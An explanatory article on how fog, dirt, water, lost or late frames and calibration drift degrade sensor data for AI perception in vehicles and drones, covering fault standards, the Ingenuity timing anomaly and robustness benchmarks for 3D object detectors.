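# Corrupted, Degraded and Missing Sensor Data in AI Perception Systems

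## How sensor data become degraded, missing or corrupted

AI perception systems use sensor measurements to estimate what surrounds a machine, such as the positions of other cars, the course of the road or the distance to the ground below. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance functions, drones and some aircraft depend on them. Engineers usually build and test these systems with sensors that are working properly. In the field, mud can cover a lens, fog can scatter a laser pulse, a connector can work loose, or a processor can deliver an image half a second late.

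Corruption is any change that makes sensor data differ from what a healthy sensor would have recorded. Degraded data still arrive, but some of their information is lost or distorted. Data are missing when they never arrive, arrive too late to be useful, or repeat an old frame (one complete image or scan). Corruption is adversarial when someone causes it on purpose, for example by shining a laser into a sensor.

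### Three sensors and the models that use them

A camera's lens focuses light onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, each behind a red, green or blue filter. An image signal processor, a small computer inside the camera, reconstructs the full colours and reduces noise before perception software receives the picture. Cameras are cheap and give the finest detail, including the colour of a traffic light. However, they need light, and they do not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from geometry.

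LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out short pulses of near-infrared laser light and times their echoes. A pulse that returns after 333 nanoseconds has travelled 100 metres, so the object is 50 metres away. Many thousands of these measurements make up a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points, each with an intensity value that records the strength of the echo. LiDAR works at night because it emits its own light.

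Automotive radars transmit radio waves at 76 to 81 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and compute the distance, angle and velocity of objects that reflect them. *The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions*, a review of vehicle sensors, gives a range of up to 30 metres for short-range units and up to 250 metres for long-range units. Radar works well in darkness and poor visibility, but its resolution is low, and waves that bounce off a wall or guardrail can produce ghost targets, which are detections where there is no object.

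Sensor data are processed by learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks. An object detector, for example, takes an image or a point cloud and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Networks differ in how they handle point clouds. PointNet takes the raw points in any order, VoxelNet first sorts them into small cubes, and PointPillars sorts them into upright columns, which speeds up the calculation. Other models combine data from several sensors into one estimate (sensor fusion), often on a map of the surroundings seen from above (a bird's-eye-view or BEV model).

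Learned components handle bad data poorly, partly because little of it appears in their training data. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, found little foggy LiDAR data to train on, because collecting and labelling it is slow and expensive. For a network trained in clear weather, a foggy scan is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike its training data. A detector also returns an output for any array of the right shape, so an empty list of boxes can mean either an empty road or a blocked lens. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, warn that if heavy rain cuts a camera's range from 100 metres to 20, the vehicle must not treat the road beyond 20 metres as clear.

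### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. For example, if a LiDAR's laser ages and loses power, that is a fault. If the scan then contains no points from a dark car 80 metres ahead, that is an error, and if the emergency brake does not act as a result, that is a failure. A fault can also cause an error without causing a failure. In this example, the brake would still work if a radar supplied the car's position.

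ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Fog is hard to classify under it, because a LiDAR in fog may have no fault. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise because a function is inadequate for the situation even though nothing has broken. Under ISO 21448, fog is a triggering condition that exposes a performance limit. Each standard requires its own evidence. Self-tests and sturdier parts help against malfunctions, whereas a performance limit requires a better sensor or a narrower operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work.

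*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" loosely for both cases and sorts faults into five categories by root cause. Exteroceptive sensors measure the world outside the vehicle.

| Origin | Example | Effect on the data | Standard that mainly applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A LiDAR's laser diode ages | Distant objects no longer register | ISO 26262 |
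| Environmental | Mud sticks to the window in front of a sensor | A blind patch | ISO 21448 |
| Calibration | Vibration shifts a LiDAR relative to a camera | The two sensors place one object in two positions | ISO 26262 |
| Software | The program that runs a sensor crashes | Data stop arriving | ISO 26262 |
| Synergistic | Moisture enters a cracked lens and condenses there | Distortion that changes from moment to moment | Both |

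The categories can overlap, and Possenti and colleagues concede that a misalignment due to ageing could fall under either standard. Their synergistic entries are the least certain of the five because they derived them by combining single faults, not from reports of sensors in use.

Research has covered these causes very unevenly. In *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, Fleck, May and colleagues (2021) warned that sensors change unpredictably over a vehicle's lifetime because each vehicle meets a different mix of weather and wear, and that nobody was validating how these changes affect AI processing. Five years later, Possenti and colleagues found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions still mostly covered weather.

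A free toolkit provides 94 routines that insert faults into recorded data: 41 for camera images, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar. Of these, 34 simulate environmental faults, 26 hardware faults and only 9 calibration faults. Faults that can vary in strength have four severity levels, from mild to extreme. Users schedule each fault as a burst, an unbroken run of affected frames, and can make some faults worsen step by step, as happens when a laser ages. The toolkit labels each frame with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor, so researchers can measure how quickly a diagnostic program detects the fault.

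The routines imitate the symptoms of faults by editing finished images and point clouds, without simulating light or electronics. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against real worn sensors. Results under "severe" laser ageing can therefore help compare two detectors, but they can't be used to estimate how many years of wear either would tolerate. Apart from the nine ready-made combinations, the toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame, whereas a car in winter may have salt on its lens, a loose bracket and fog ahead at the same time.

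### Dirt and water on a lens

A camera lens focused on the road gathers light from each distant point across the full width of its opening and brings it together on one pixel. A speck of dirt on the outer glass is too close to be in focus, so it blocks a little of the light headed for many pixels and appears in the image as a soft, blurred patch. A clump of mud wide enough to cover the whole opening, as seen from a given pixel, blocks all the light from the scene to that pixel.

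Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, imitate both cases. They start from nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings from a car with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. For a translucent film such as mist or thin haze on the glass, they compute the soiled image as

I′ = I · (1 − M) + G ∗ (I · M)

Here I is the original image, and M is a mask that runs from 0 on clean glass to 1 under the film, with softened edges. The masks come from WoodScape, a collection of images from soiled fisheye cameras. G is a Gaussian blur, and ∗ means that the blur is applied to the masked part of the image. The formula leaves pixels unchanged where M is 0. Where M is 1, the first term is zero and each pixel becomes a weighted average of the square around it, which is 15 to 251 pixels wide. Averaging removes edges and texture but preserves average brightness, so a white van behind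 the film appears as a pale smudge.

Opaque dirt needs a different formula. Kumar and colleagues add three layers of dirt patches to the image, multiply them by an opacity between 0.1 and 0.3, and limit the results to between 0 and 255, the range of a pixel's brightness. Later processing cannot recover the scene from a pixel at either limit alone, because that pixel has the same value whatever was behind the dirt.

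The effects differ in how much they lower the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how well two images agree in structure and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. On 5,000 random images per camera, the translucent film lowered the score by 0.074 on average. Dirt lowered it by 0.43 at the lightest setting and 0.88 at the heaviest. A separate water-droplet effect, which smears the picture in one direction, lowered it by 0.28 to 0.45. Kumar and colleagues judged the realism of the effects by eye and did not compare them with images from lenses they had physically soiled, so the figures rank the synthetic effects but are weak evidence of how much dirt would degrade the images from a particular car.

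Drops on a camera's window can blur its view more than falling rain does. Smith and colleagues, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, ran cameras, LiDARs and radars at an open site from January 2022 to March 2024. The sensors were aimed at fixed targets up to 250 metres away and surrounded by weather instruments. On 20 October 2022, a violent downpour was followed by hours of light rain at less than 7 millimetres an hour. The light rain at times blurred the camera's view of its test target more than the heavier rain had, because drops had formed on the window of the camera housing. The comparison is incomplete because the worst of the downpour came before there was enough light to judge the camera, but rainfall rate alone would still have been a misleading measure of how degraded the camera's view was.

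### Fog in the path of the light

Fog degrades sensor data because its droplets scatter light out of the beam. The share of light that gets through R metres of fog is exp(−aR), where a is the extinction coefficient, a measure of how dense the fog is. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a set of simulated driving scenes with three densities of fog, defines visibility V as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast. Then exp(−aV) = 0.05, which gives V = ln 20 / a, or roughly 3/a. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses the same rule. A coefficient of 0.02 per metre therefore means a visibility of 150 metres. Possenti and colleagues use a 2% threshold in their toolkit, which gives a visibility of 196 metres for the same fog, so visibilities from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same threshold.

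For a camera, Panwar and colleagues mix the object's brightness J with the brightness A of the foggy air:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−aR)

When a = 0.02, t is 0.37 at 50 metres, so the object contributes 37% of the mixture and grey air contributes the rest.

LiDAR loses more, since its light has to cross the fog twice. Hahner and colleagues derive the effect from a general model of a laser echo. In clear air, the power that returns from a solid object falls as 1/R², because the reflected light spreads out. Fog weakens the pulse by exp(−aR) on the way out and by the same factor on the way back, so the returned power falls as

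exp(−2aR) / R²

Dividing this by the clear-air value at the same distance cancels the R² and leaves exp(−2aR), the effect of the fog alone. With a = 0.02 per metre and R = 50 metres, this is exp(−2 × 0.02 × 50) = exp(−2), so the fog leaves about 13.5% of the clear-air return. At 100 metres it leaves 1.8%, and at the visibility distance of 150 metres it leaves 0.25%. At such levels, the sensor may still detect a reflective road sign but not a dark coat.

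Fog also scatters some of the light straight back to the sensor, producing an echo that is strongest close to the car. A LiDAR commonly reports the strongest echo of each pulse. If the fog's echo exceeds the weakened echo from an object, the sensor reports a phantom point in mid-air and misses the object. Hahner and colleagues calculate a case in which the echo from thick fog exceeds that from a solid object only 30 metres away. Some LiDARs can also report the last echo of each pulse, which reduces the number of phantom points but doesn't eliminate them.

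The phantom points that fog adds to a LiDAR scan are not spread evenly around the car. In one recording made in real fog, Hahner and colleagues found many of them on the side where open ground lay behind a guardrail, and hardly any on the side where a hill rose next to the road. The hill returned a stronger echo than the fog, while the open ground did not. This is a reason to distrust the simplest simulation of fog, which Kumar and colleagues offer for LiDAR and which deletes points at random, each with an equal chance of removal. It thins out near and far objects alike and adds no phantom points, so a model that passes such a test has not been tested on the pattern that fog produces.

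Outdoor measurements partly support the formula. During a fog in August 2022, when visibility dropped as low as 49 metres, Smith and colleagues found that the intensity of a LiDAR target's reflection rose as the air cleared, until visibility reached about 750 metres, as the formula predicts. However, the number of points on the target was higher in the fog than afterwards. They suggest that the target's wet surface scattered more light back, an effect the formula omits because it covers only the air.

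### Water on a radar's cover

Fog droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres, far less than a radar's 4-millimetre wavelength, so the waves pass them almost undisturbed. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in their simulated fog unchanged. A film of water on the radome, the cover in front of the antenna, weakens the signal more, because liquid water strongly absorbs and reflects millimetre waves and the signal crosses the film both on the way out and on the way back.

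The resulting loss of range follows from the radar equation, in which the echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance. An object at twice the distance returns a sixteenth of the power, a drop of 12 decibels (dB; every 10 dB is a factor of ten). A film that weakens the signal by 6 dB in each direction therefore halves the distance at which the radar can detect a given object.

Kang, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies*, measured how much water, mud and dust on a plastic plate weakened radar signals at 76 to 81 GHz. Three millilitres of water weakened the signal by more than 20 dB where the film was thickest. A film that thick over the whole radome would cut the radar's range to a tenth. A 2-millimetre layer of wet mud reduced the signal by 8 to 17 dB, but by at most 3 dB after ten minutes in a warm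 oven. Dry dust also reduced it by no more than 3 dB. Kang and colleagues equate this 3 dB loss with a 10% loss of range, but their equation gives closer to 30% for 3 dB each way, though they measured that much only where the dust was deepest. The plate lay flat in the water test, so the water could pool. Much of it would run off an upright radome, so damp dirt, which sticks, may be the more lasting problem on the road.

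Frost does similar damage. *Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* describes how a thin layer on the cover reflects and scatters both the outgoing and the returning signal. Water also stays on the cover after the rain stops. *A Review on Rainfall Measurement Based on Commercial Microwave Links* notes that, on links between phone masts, the film of water on an antenna's cover keeps weakening the signal until it evaporates.

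Smith and colleagues found the same lag in car radar. In the October downpour, which peaked at 112 millimetres an hour and brought some hail, the echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 dB and took time to recover after the rain had passed. A fog in March 2022 gave clearer evidence of the lag. Visibility stayed consistently low from about three in the morning, but the radar echoes kept weakening for hours. Smith and colleagues attributed this to droplets gathering on the radar and the targets. FogDrive's unchanged radar data therefore represent the effect of foggy air reasonably well, but underestimate the signal loss once a radar has been in fog for hours.

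### Lost, frozen and late frames

Data can also fail to arrive, and the way they are lost affects the software that depends on them. A broken connection may cut off a whole sensor, while lost data packets may remove only the lower half of an image or one sector of a LiDAR scan. The toolkit of Possenti and colleagues treats these cases separately. When it simulates a crash of the program that runs a LiDAR or radar, it delivers an empty scan, but for a camera it keeps delivering the last good picture. An empty scan is easy to notice, whereas a frozen picture is still sharp and well exposed and shows a plausible street. Only a stale timestamp or an exact match with the previous frame reveals that the picture is old.

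Late frames cause a subtler error. The toolkit delays data by one, two, four or eight frames, or 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera or LiDAR running at ten frames a second. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres in 0.8 seconds. If a fusion model combines a late image with a current LiDAR scan, the same vehicle appears in two positions, with nothing to indicate which is out of date.

Calibration drift misaligns sensor data in space, much as a delay misaligns them in time. To combine sensors, software needs to know exactly where each one sits on the vehicle and which way it points. Vibration, heat and ageing change these values slowly, while a knock or a repair can change them suddenly. A camera that has turned by one degree misplaces an object 50 metres away by 87 centimetres, about half the width of a car, even though its image quality is unaffected. Possenti and colleagues point out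 that many fusion methods give less weight to a sensor whose data look poor, and that this does not help when each sensor appears healthy on its own. The drift can be detected only by comparing data from different sensors.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

A well-documented timing fault occurred on Mars on 22 May 2021, during the sixth flight of Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled with NASA's Perseverance rover. Ingenuity was flying at a height of 10 metres and a speed of 4 metres a second. The case is useful here because the helicopter's navigation software was a conventional estimation program rather than a learned model, so every step between the bad data and the bad behaviour can be examined.

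NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains how the aircraft estimated its motion. An inertial measurement unit recorded accelerations and rotations, and the software added these up to estimate position, velocity and tilt. Small errors accumulate in this process, so the software corrected its estimates using images from a downward-facing camera, which took 30 a second. For each image, it used the timestamp to predict where known ground features, such as rocks and sand ripples, should appear, then adjusted its estimates based on the difference between their predicted and actual positions in the image. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* calls this a well-established technique, but notes that the program must know exactly how much time separates the images.

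About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the delivery of images lost a single frame and gave every later image a wrong timestamp. NASA does not give the size of the timing error, but one frame interval is 33 milliseconds, in which the helicopter moved 13 centimetres. The lost frame itself was trivial, but the wrong timestamps made the program compare each image with a prediction for the wrong moment, find a mismatch, and correct its estimates for an error that did not exist. The flight controls, which reacted to those estimates 500 times a second, tilted the helicopter to compensate. A tilt sweeps the ground quickly across the camera's view, so each needless manoeuvre probably enlarged the next mismatch. For the rest of its route, Ingenuity swung back and forth, at times rolling and pitching more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked.

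No check of image quality would have caught this, since the images after the glitch were as good as those before it. The helicopter survived because its engineers had given the flight control a wide stability margin, including a tolerance for timing errors, and had programmed it to ignore the camera in the last phase of descent to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground. Once Ingenuity was no longer using the images, the oscillation stopped, and the helicopter levelled out and landed within about 5 metres of its intended spot.

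## What degraded data do to object detectors and other learned models

Engineers could check Ingenuity's navigation software step by step, but nobody writes the steps inside a neural network. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network makes few errors on its training data, which doesn't establish how it will handle other kinds of data. Fog, mud and a failed camera all cause a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

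### Why clean training data are not enough

Image networks tend to rely on fine texture because it is a dependable clue when every training image is sharp, but blur removes it. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models, most of which use only cameras. They found that simulated motion blur hardly changes the distribution of pixel values but lowers accuracy considerably. In their online *RoboBEV* result tables, the camera-only detector DETR3D scores 0.42 on clean images, 0.40 on artificially brightened ones and 0.27 on blurred ones. These are nuScenes detection scores (NDS), which run from 0 to 1 and combine mean average precision (mAP), a measure that rewards finding objects without false detections, with errors in position, size, heading and speed. The drop under blur is consistent with a reliance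 on fine texture, although blur also destroys information that any detector would need.

Stored statistics cause a second problem. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a range that later layers can use. During training, such a layer records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each signal. In use, it converts a signal x into

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are learned constants. The next step typically sets negative values to zero.

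Suppose a filter responds to edges, with μ = 0, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = −1. In clear air, the border between a car's dark window and its pale door gives x = 4, so y = 4/2 − 1 = 1, and the filter detects the edge. In fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast. The same border now gives x = 1.48 and y = 0.74 − 1 = −0.26, which becomes zero. The edge is still in the image, but later layers receive no signal from it. If σ were computed from equally faded images, it would be 0.74, and y would be 1 again. Real fog fades distant objects more than near ones, so no single value of σ would restore them all.

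### Misses, false objects, wrong distances and misplaced confidence

When enough of these signals disappear, the detector's confidence in an object drops below the reporting threshold, and the detector misses the object. Corruption that adds structure can produce false objects, as when fog echoes in a LiDAR scan form a cluster that resembles a pedestrian.

A wrong distance is harder to notice than a missed object, because the detector still reports the object. SurroundDepth, a network that estimates distances from several cameras, has an average error of 28% of the true distance on clean images. In tests by Xie and colleagues, this rose to 42% in simulated snow and 49% when some cameras were lost. Some detectors estimate a distance for every pixel and use it to place image features on a bird's-eye-view map, so a wrong distance puts the object in the wrong place on the map. BEVDepth, one of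 these detectors, kept 57% of its clean score on average over eight corruptions. DETR3D, which does not estimate these distances, kept 71%, but it also used larger images and was pre-trained on a related task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance estimate.

Confidence can go wrong separately from the boxes. A detector is well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts boxes into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

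ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of boxes in bin b, and N is the total number of boxes. If fog leaves the confidence at 0.9 while only 60 of 100 boxes are correct, the gap in that bin is 0.3.

ECE covers only the boxes that a detector reports. A detector behind a muddy lens could find one car in ten, report it with high confidence, be right, and have an excellent calibration error. Nor does mAP measure calibration, since it depends on the order of the confidence values and would stay the same if all of them were halved. The main 3D benchmarks rank models by mAP or NDS. They show how much accuracy a detector loses in fog, but not whether its confidence falls accordingly. (Language-based driving models can even give a fluent answer without any usable image.)

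### Measuring the loss

Most corruption benchmarks follow the design of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for image classifiers. They applied 15 corruptions to photographs, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five severities each. For each corruption c, they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

CE(c) = Σ_s E_model(c, s) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(c, s)

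E is the error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean over all 15 corruptions. An mCE of 100% means as many errors as the baseline, and lower is better. Later benchmarks use other baselines, so mCE values from different benchmarks cannot be compared.

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) tested object detectors on the same 15 corruptions. Its rules prohibit training on these corruptions and provide four others, including spatter and speckle noise, for checks during development. Without this rule, a network could learn to handle the noise from one routine and still fail on any other damage.

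A simpler measure is the share of clean accuracy that a model retains:

R(c) = average over severities of score(c, s) / clean score

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of its clean-data score that a detector retains on corrupted data, called resistance ability. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports the share lost, called relative corruption error. A lower clean score can by itself increase the share retained, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) points out. A detector that scores 80 on clean data and 60 on corrupted data retains 75%. One that scores 70 and 56 retains 80%, although it is worse on both.

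A detector's average score across corruptions can hide a dangerous weakness to one of them. Suppose detector A retains 70% of its clean score under each of eight corruptions, while detector B retains 79% under seven of them but only 7% in snow. B's average is (7 × 79% + 7%) / 8 = 70%, the same as A's.

SOLOFusion has the best mean corruption error (mCE) of all the camera-only detectors in RoboBEV, 92.86% against the DETR3D baseline's 100%, and retains 65% of its clean score on average. In snow, however, its score falls from 0.538 to 0.138, about a quarter of its clean score and lower than DETR3D's 0.191. A carmaker that chose its detector by the average would have picked one of the worse options for a snowy country.

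### The main 3D benchmarks

Four benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 supply most of the comparable results. Each corrupts existing driving recordings with software and tests models trained on the originals.

| Benchmark | Corrupted sensors | Corruptions | Severities | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR | 27 | 5 | 24 detectors |
| Robo3D | LiDAR | 8 | 3 | LiDAR detectors and segmentation networks |
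| RoboBEV | Mainly cameras | 8 | 3 | 33 models for four tasks |
| MultiCorrupt | Camera and LiDAR | 10 | 3 | 5 camera-LiDAR detectors |

Dong and colleagues sorted their corruptions into five levels (weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment) and applied them to the KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo datasets. Robo3D covers fog, snow, wet ground, motion blur, missing laser beams, interference from other LiDARs, incomplete echoes and a switch to a different LiDAR. RoboBEV includes lost cameras and dropped frames. MultiCorrupt gives some severities in physical units, such as fog visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres.

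Researchers still use these tests. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) uses Robo3D, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses the 27 corruptions of Dong and colleagues. The name "nuScenes-C" can refer to either the dataset of Dong and colleagues or the quite different one in RoboBEV.

In Dong and colleagues' test on nuScenes, the camera-only detectors lost the most accuracy when the data were corrupted. FCOS3D and PGD, which process each camera's image separately, lost an average of 57% and 54% of their clean mAP. DETR3D and BEVFormer, which combine the views, lost 46% and 45%. CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector, lost 16%, and BEVFusion, which uses both sensors, lost 11%. These averages give only a rough ranking of the three types because they cover different sets of corruptions. Camera noise, for example,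 doesn't affect a LiDAR detector.

### Which corruptions hurt most

How much degraded data harm a model depends largely on which sensor it relies on. The table gives the share of their score on clean data that three models retained, averaged over severities. MapTR uses camera and LiDAR data to map lane lines and other map elements. Its results come from *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (Hao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

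| Corruption | DETR3D, cameras only (RoboBEV) | BEVFusion, cameras and LiDAR (MultiCorrupt) | MapTR, cameras and LiDAR (Hao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost cameras | 68% | – | 79% |
| Dropped camera frames | 62% | 97% | 75% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 87% | 70% |
| Low light | 66% | 97% | – |
| Fog | 93% | 75% | 68% |
| Snow | 45% | 77% | 20% |

Snow hurts DETR3D and MapTR most. BEVFusion loses little when camera frames disappear and much more when fog or snow also affects its LiDAR. Its worst result in MultiCorrupt, 68%, comes from removing laser beams. Comparisons between rows need caution because RoboBEV's fog affects only images, while MultiCorrupt's also alters the point cloud, and because the tasks differ. Painted lane lines are thin and lie flat on the road, which may be why snow degrades MapTR's output so much.

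RoboBEV's lost-camera test removes two, four or five of six cameras. Its dropped-frame test removes each image with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so both tests delete the same number of images on average. Dropped frames still reduced DETR3D's performance slightly more than lost cameras did.

Losing most of the cameras at once is far more damaging than camera loss averaged over all severities. *RESBev* (2026) scores four models from 0 to 100 on the overlap between the predicted and true maps. At the highest severity of camera loss, LSS fell from 33.0 to 5.6 and SimpleBEV from 55.7 to 11.2, while BEVFormer fell from 46.7 to 23.9.

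The difference between camera and LiDAR detectors is clearest under noise. In Dong and colleagues' tests, Gaussian noise in the images cut FCOS3D's mAP from 23.9 to 4.0 and BEVFormer's from 41.7 to 15.0, while Gaussian noise in the point cloud cut CenterPoint's mAP only from 59.3 to 45.8. They suggest that LiDAR detectors tolerate noise because ordinary LiDAR scans already contain some.

LiDAR detectors lost the most accuracy from errors in correcting for the car's motion, which leave no visible mark on the sensor. A car moves while its LiDAR completes a scan, so software shifts the points to where they would have been at a single moment. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to this correction, CenterPoint's mAP fell to 11.0 and BEVFusion's fell from 68.5 to 27.6. Cutting off part of the LiDAR's field of view was nearly as harmful. Dong and colleagues conclude that motion-related corruptions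 are the most threatening, but the ranking depends on the size of the errors they chose to inject.

Dong and colleagues found that weather lowered scores much more on KITTI than on nuScenes, their two main datasets. Snow cut the score of Focals Conv, a camera-LiDAR detector, from 85.9 to 34.8 on KITTI, but BEVFusion's score on nuScenes fell only from 68.5 to 62.8. They think nuScenes models are less affected because their training data include rain. The scoring rules probably contribute too. On KITTI, a car counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, while the nuScenes rule uses the distance between the boxes' centres, so a box of the wrong size can still count.

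Thai and colleagues repeated the KITTI test in 2026 with 20 corruptions and a version of Focals Conv, which lost 14% on average, 60% in snow and almost nothing from LiDAR interference. Detectors can avoid such a large loss in snow. RoboFusion, a newer detector that scores 88.0 on clean data, has a published score of 85.3 in snow, though Thai and colleagues treat published scores as context because the test conditions differ.

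### Mud on a simulated camera

None of the four 3D benchmarks includes dirt on a lens. In *Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, Csikor and Hollósi (2026) test how it affects detectors that find pedestrians and vehicles in single images. They used a driving simulator to produce 7,288 clean images from six scenes, then rendered each with ten increasing levels of mud. They ran six families of detectors, including several versions of the widely used YOLO, on the images without further training.

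To measure mud coverage, Csikor and Hollósi compared each muddy image with its clean counterpart and counted the pixels whose brightness had changed by more than a threshold. This works for opaque mud but probably undercounts a translucent film, which can blur an image while barely changing its brightness. Their robustness index is 1 minus the average relative loss over four accuracy measures.

All six model families lost accuracy. The smallest version of a model usually lost the most, even where it had done well on clean images. Medium-sized versions lost much less, and the largest versions were only slightly more robust than those. YOLOv11 was the most robust family at nearly every level of mud.

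The index did not fall steadily as the mud spread. It dipped at about 12% coverage and was higher at neighbouring levels. To explain the dip, Csikor and Hollósi calculated how far the mud was concentrated in the middle of the image:

CCI = Σ D · w / Σ w, with w = exp(−r² / 2σ²)

D is 1 for a muddy pixel and 0 for a clean one, r is the pixel's distance from the image centre, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off towards the edges. This centre concentration index peaked at about 12% coverage, where the detectors did worst. Mud near the centre could plausibly explain the poor detection, because distant road users often appear small and near the centre, where one patch can hide them completely. But this is only a correlation, since the simulator placed the mud at random and its amount and position changed together. A stronger test would keep the amount fixed and move the patch.

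### Whether higher clean accuracy brings robustness

Dong and colleagues found that detectors with higher accuracy on clean data generally also have higher accuracy on corrupted data. Xie and colleagues found the same correlation, but models with higher clean accuracy did not necessarily retain a larger share of it on corrupted data.

A detector's lead on clean images can disappear when the images are corrupted. In RoboBEV, Sparse4D scores 0.544 on clean images and DETR3D scores 0.422, but both average 0.299 over the eight corruptions. Rankings can also reverse. In *RESBev*, SimpleBEV produces the best map when all cameras work but falls behind BEVFormer at the highest severity of camera loss, where it keeps only 20% of its score and BEVFormer keeps 51%.

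Dong and colleagues see a possible trade-off between efficiency and robustness. The two LiDAR detectors on KITTI that lost the largest share of their accuracy, PointPillars (16%) and 3DSSD (24%), were both designed for speed, and the results for small models in the mud study also fit this pattern. Clean accuracy is therefore useful for ruling out weak models, but a poor guide for choosing between good ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) plots detectors' accuracy under corruption against their size, but only at severity 3, so its plots cannot show whether a model that performs well at that level fails at severity 4.

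### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real failures

There is some evidence that results on simulated bad weather match results on real bad weather. Dong and colleagues compared simulations with real recordings and found the results consistent. Volk, Müller and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained detectors on images with simulated rain, including drops on the windscreen, and these did better on real rain than detectors trained with generic noise, so the simulation must have captured something about real rain that noise does not.

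Studies agree on the general pattern, but that is not enough to predict how often a particular car will miss a pedestrian. Some simulations simplify the physics. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates rain by removing LiDAR points at random, and Kumar and colleagues simulate fog the same way. Benchmark designers also choose severities that are useful for comparing models. Xie and colleagues set theirs so that corruption would not destroy performance entirely. When they simulated LiDAR failure, they kept the points in a 90-degree sector ahead of the car because the models did so badly without any, although a real LiDAR that loses power returns no points at all.

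Most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time, but real conditions also combine, and separate tests can miss which combinations are most harmful. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object* found that the loss from an obstructed view and a distorting windscreen together is not simply the sum of the separate losses. Hao and colleagues found that MapTR lost 21% of its clean accuracy with camera failure alone and 15% with LiDAR interference alone, but 42% with both. When camera failure was paired with another LiDAR corruption, which alone caused a loss of under 2%, the combined loss was almost exactly the sum.

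Recordings from real bad weather avoid these problems but have others. Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, used them because most earlier evaluations relied on KITTI, which has only clear weather. As Dong and colleagues note, bad-weather datasets are usually small and come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the clear-weather data, so a lower score may not be due to the weather.

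The evidence is weakest for dirt. Csikor and Hollósi had not yet tested their detectors on real muddy lenses, and they describe their figures as comparisons under identical conditions, not as validation for road use. The detectors were trained on real photographs, so the simulated streets were a distribution shift even before mud was added. Two of the six "clean" scenes also contained snow or rain. The finding that small models are fragile agrees with the LiDAR results and may well carry over to real dirt, but the dirt coverage at which a detector becomes unsafe has to be measured on the actual camera.

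## Vision-language models that answer without usable images

When a camera image is black, an object detector may return no boxes, but a vision-language model may reply that a car is going straight ahead. Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text as output, so a user can ask about a road scene in ordinary language. Developers use them to describe scenes, predict what other road users will do, recommend actions and plan a car's path. They also hope that the models' written explanations will make their decisions easier to check.

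*VGGDrive* (2026) builds on Qwen2.5-VL, a typical vision-language model. An image encoder turns pictures from up to six cameras into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process. The question becomes tokens too. The language model takes in both sets together and writes its reply piece by piece. For path planning, the text also includes the car's own motion and a navigation command.

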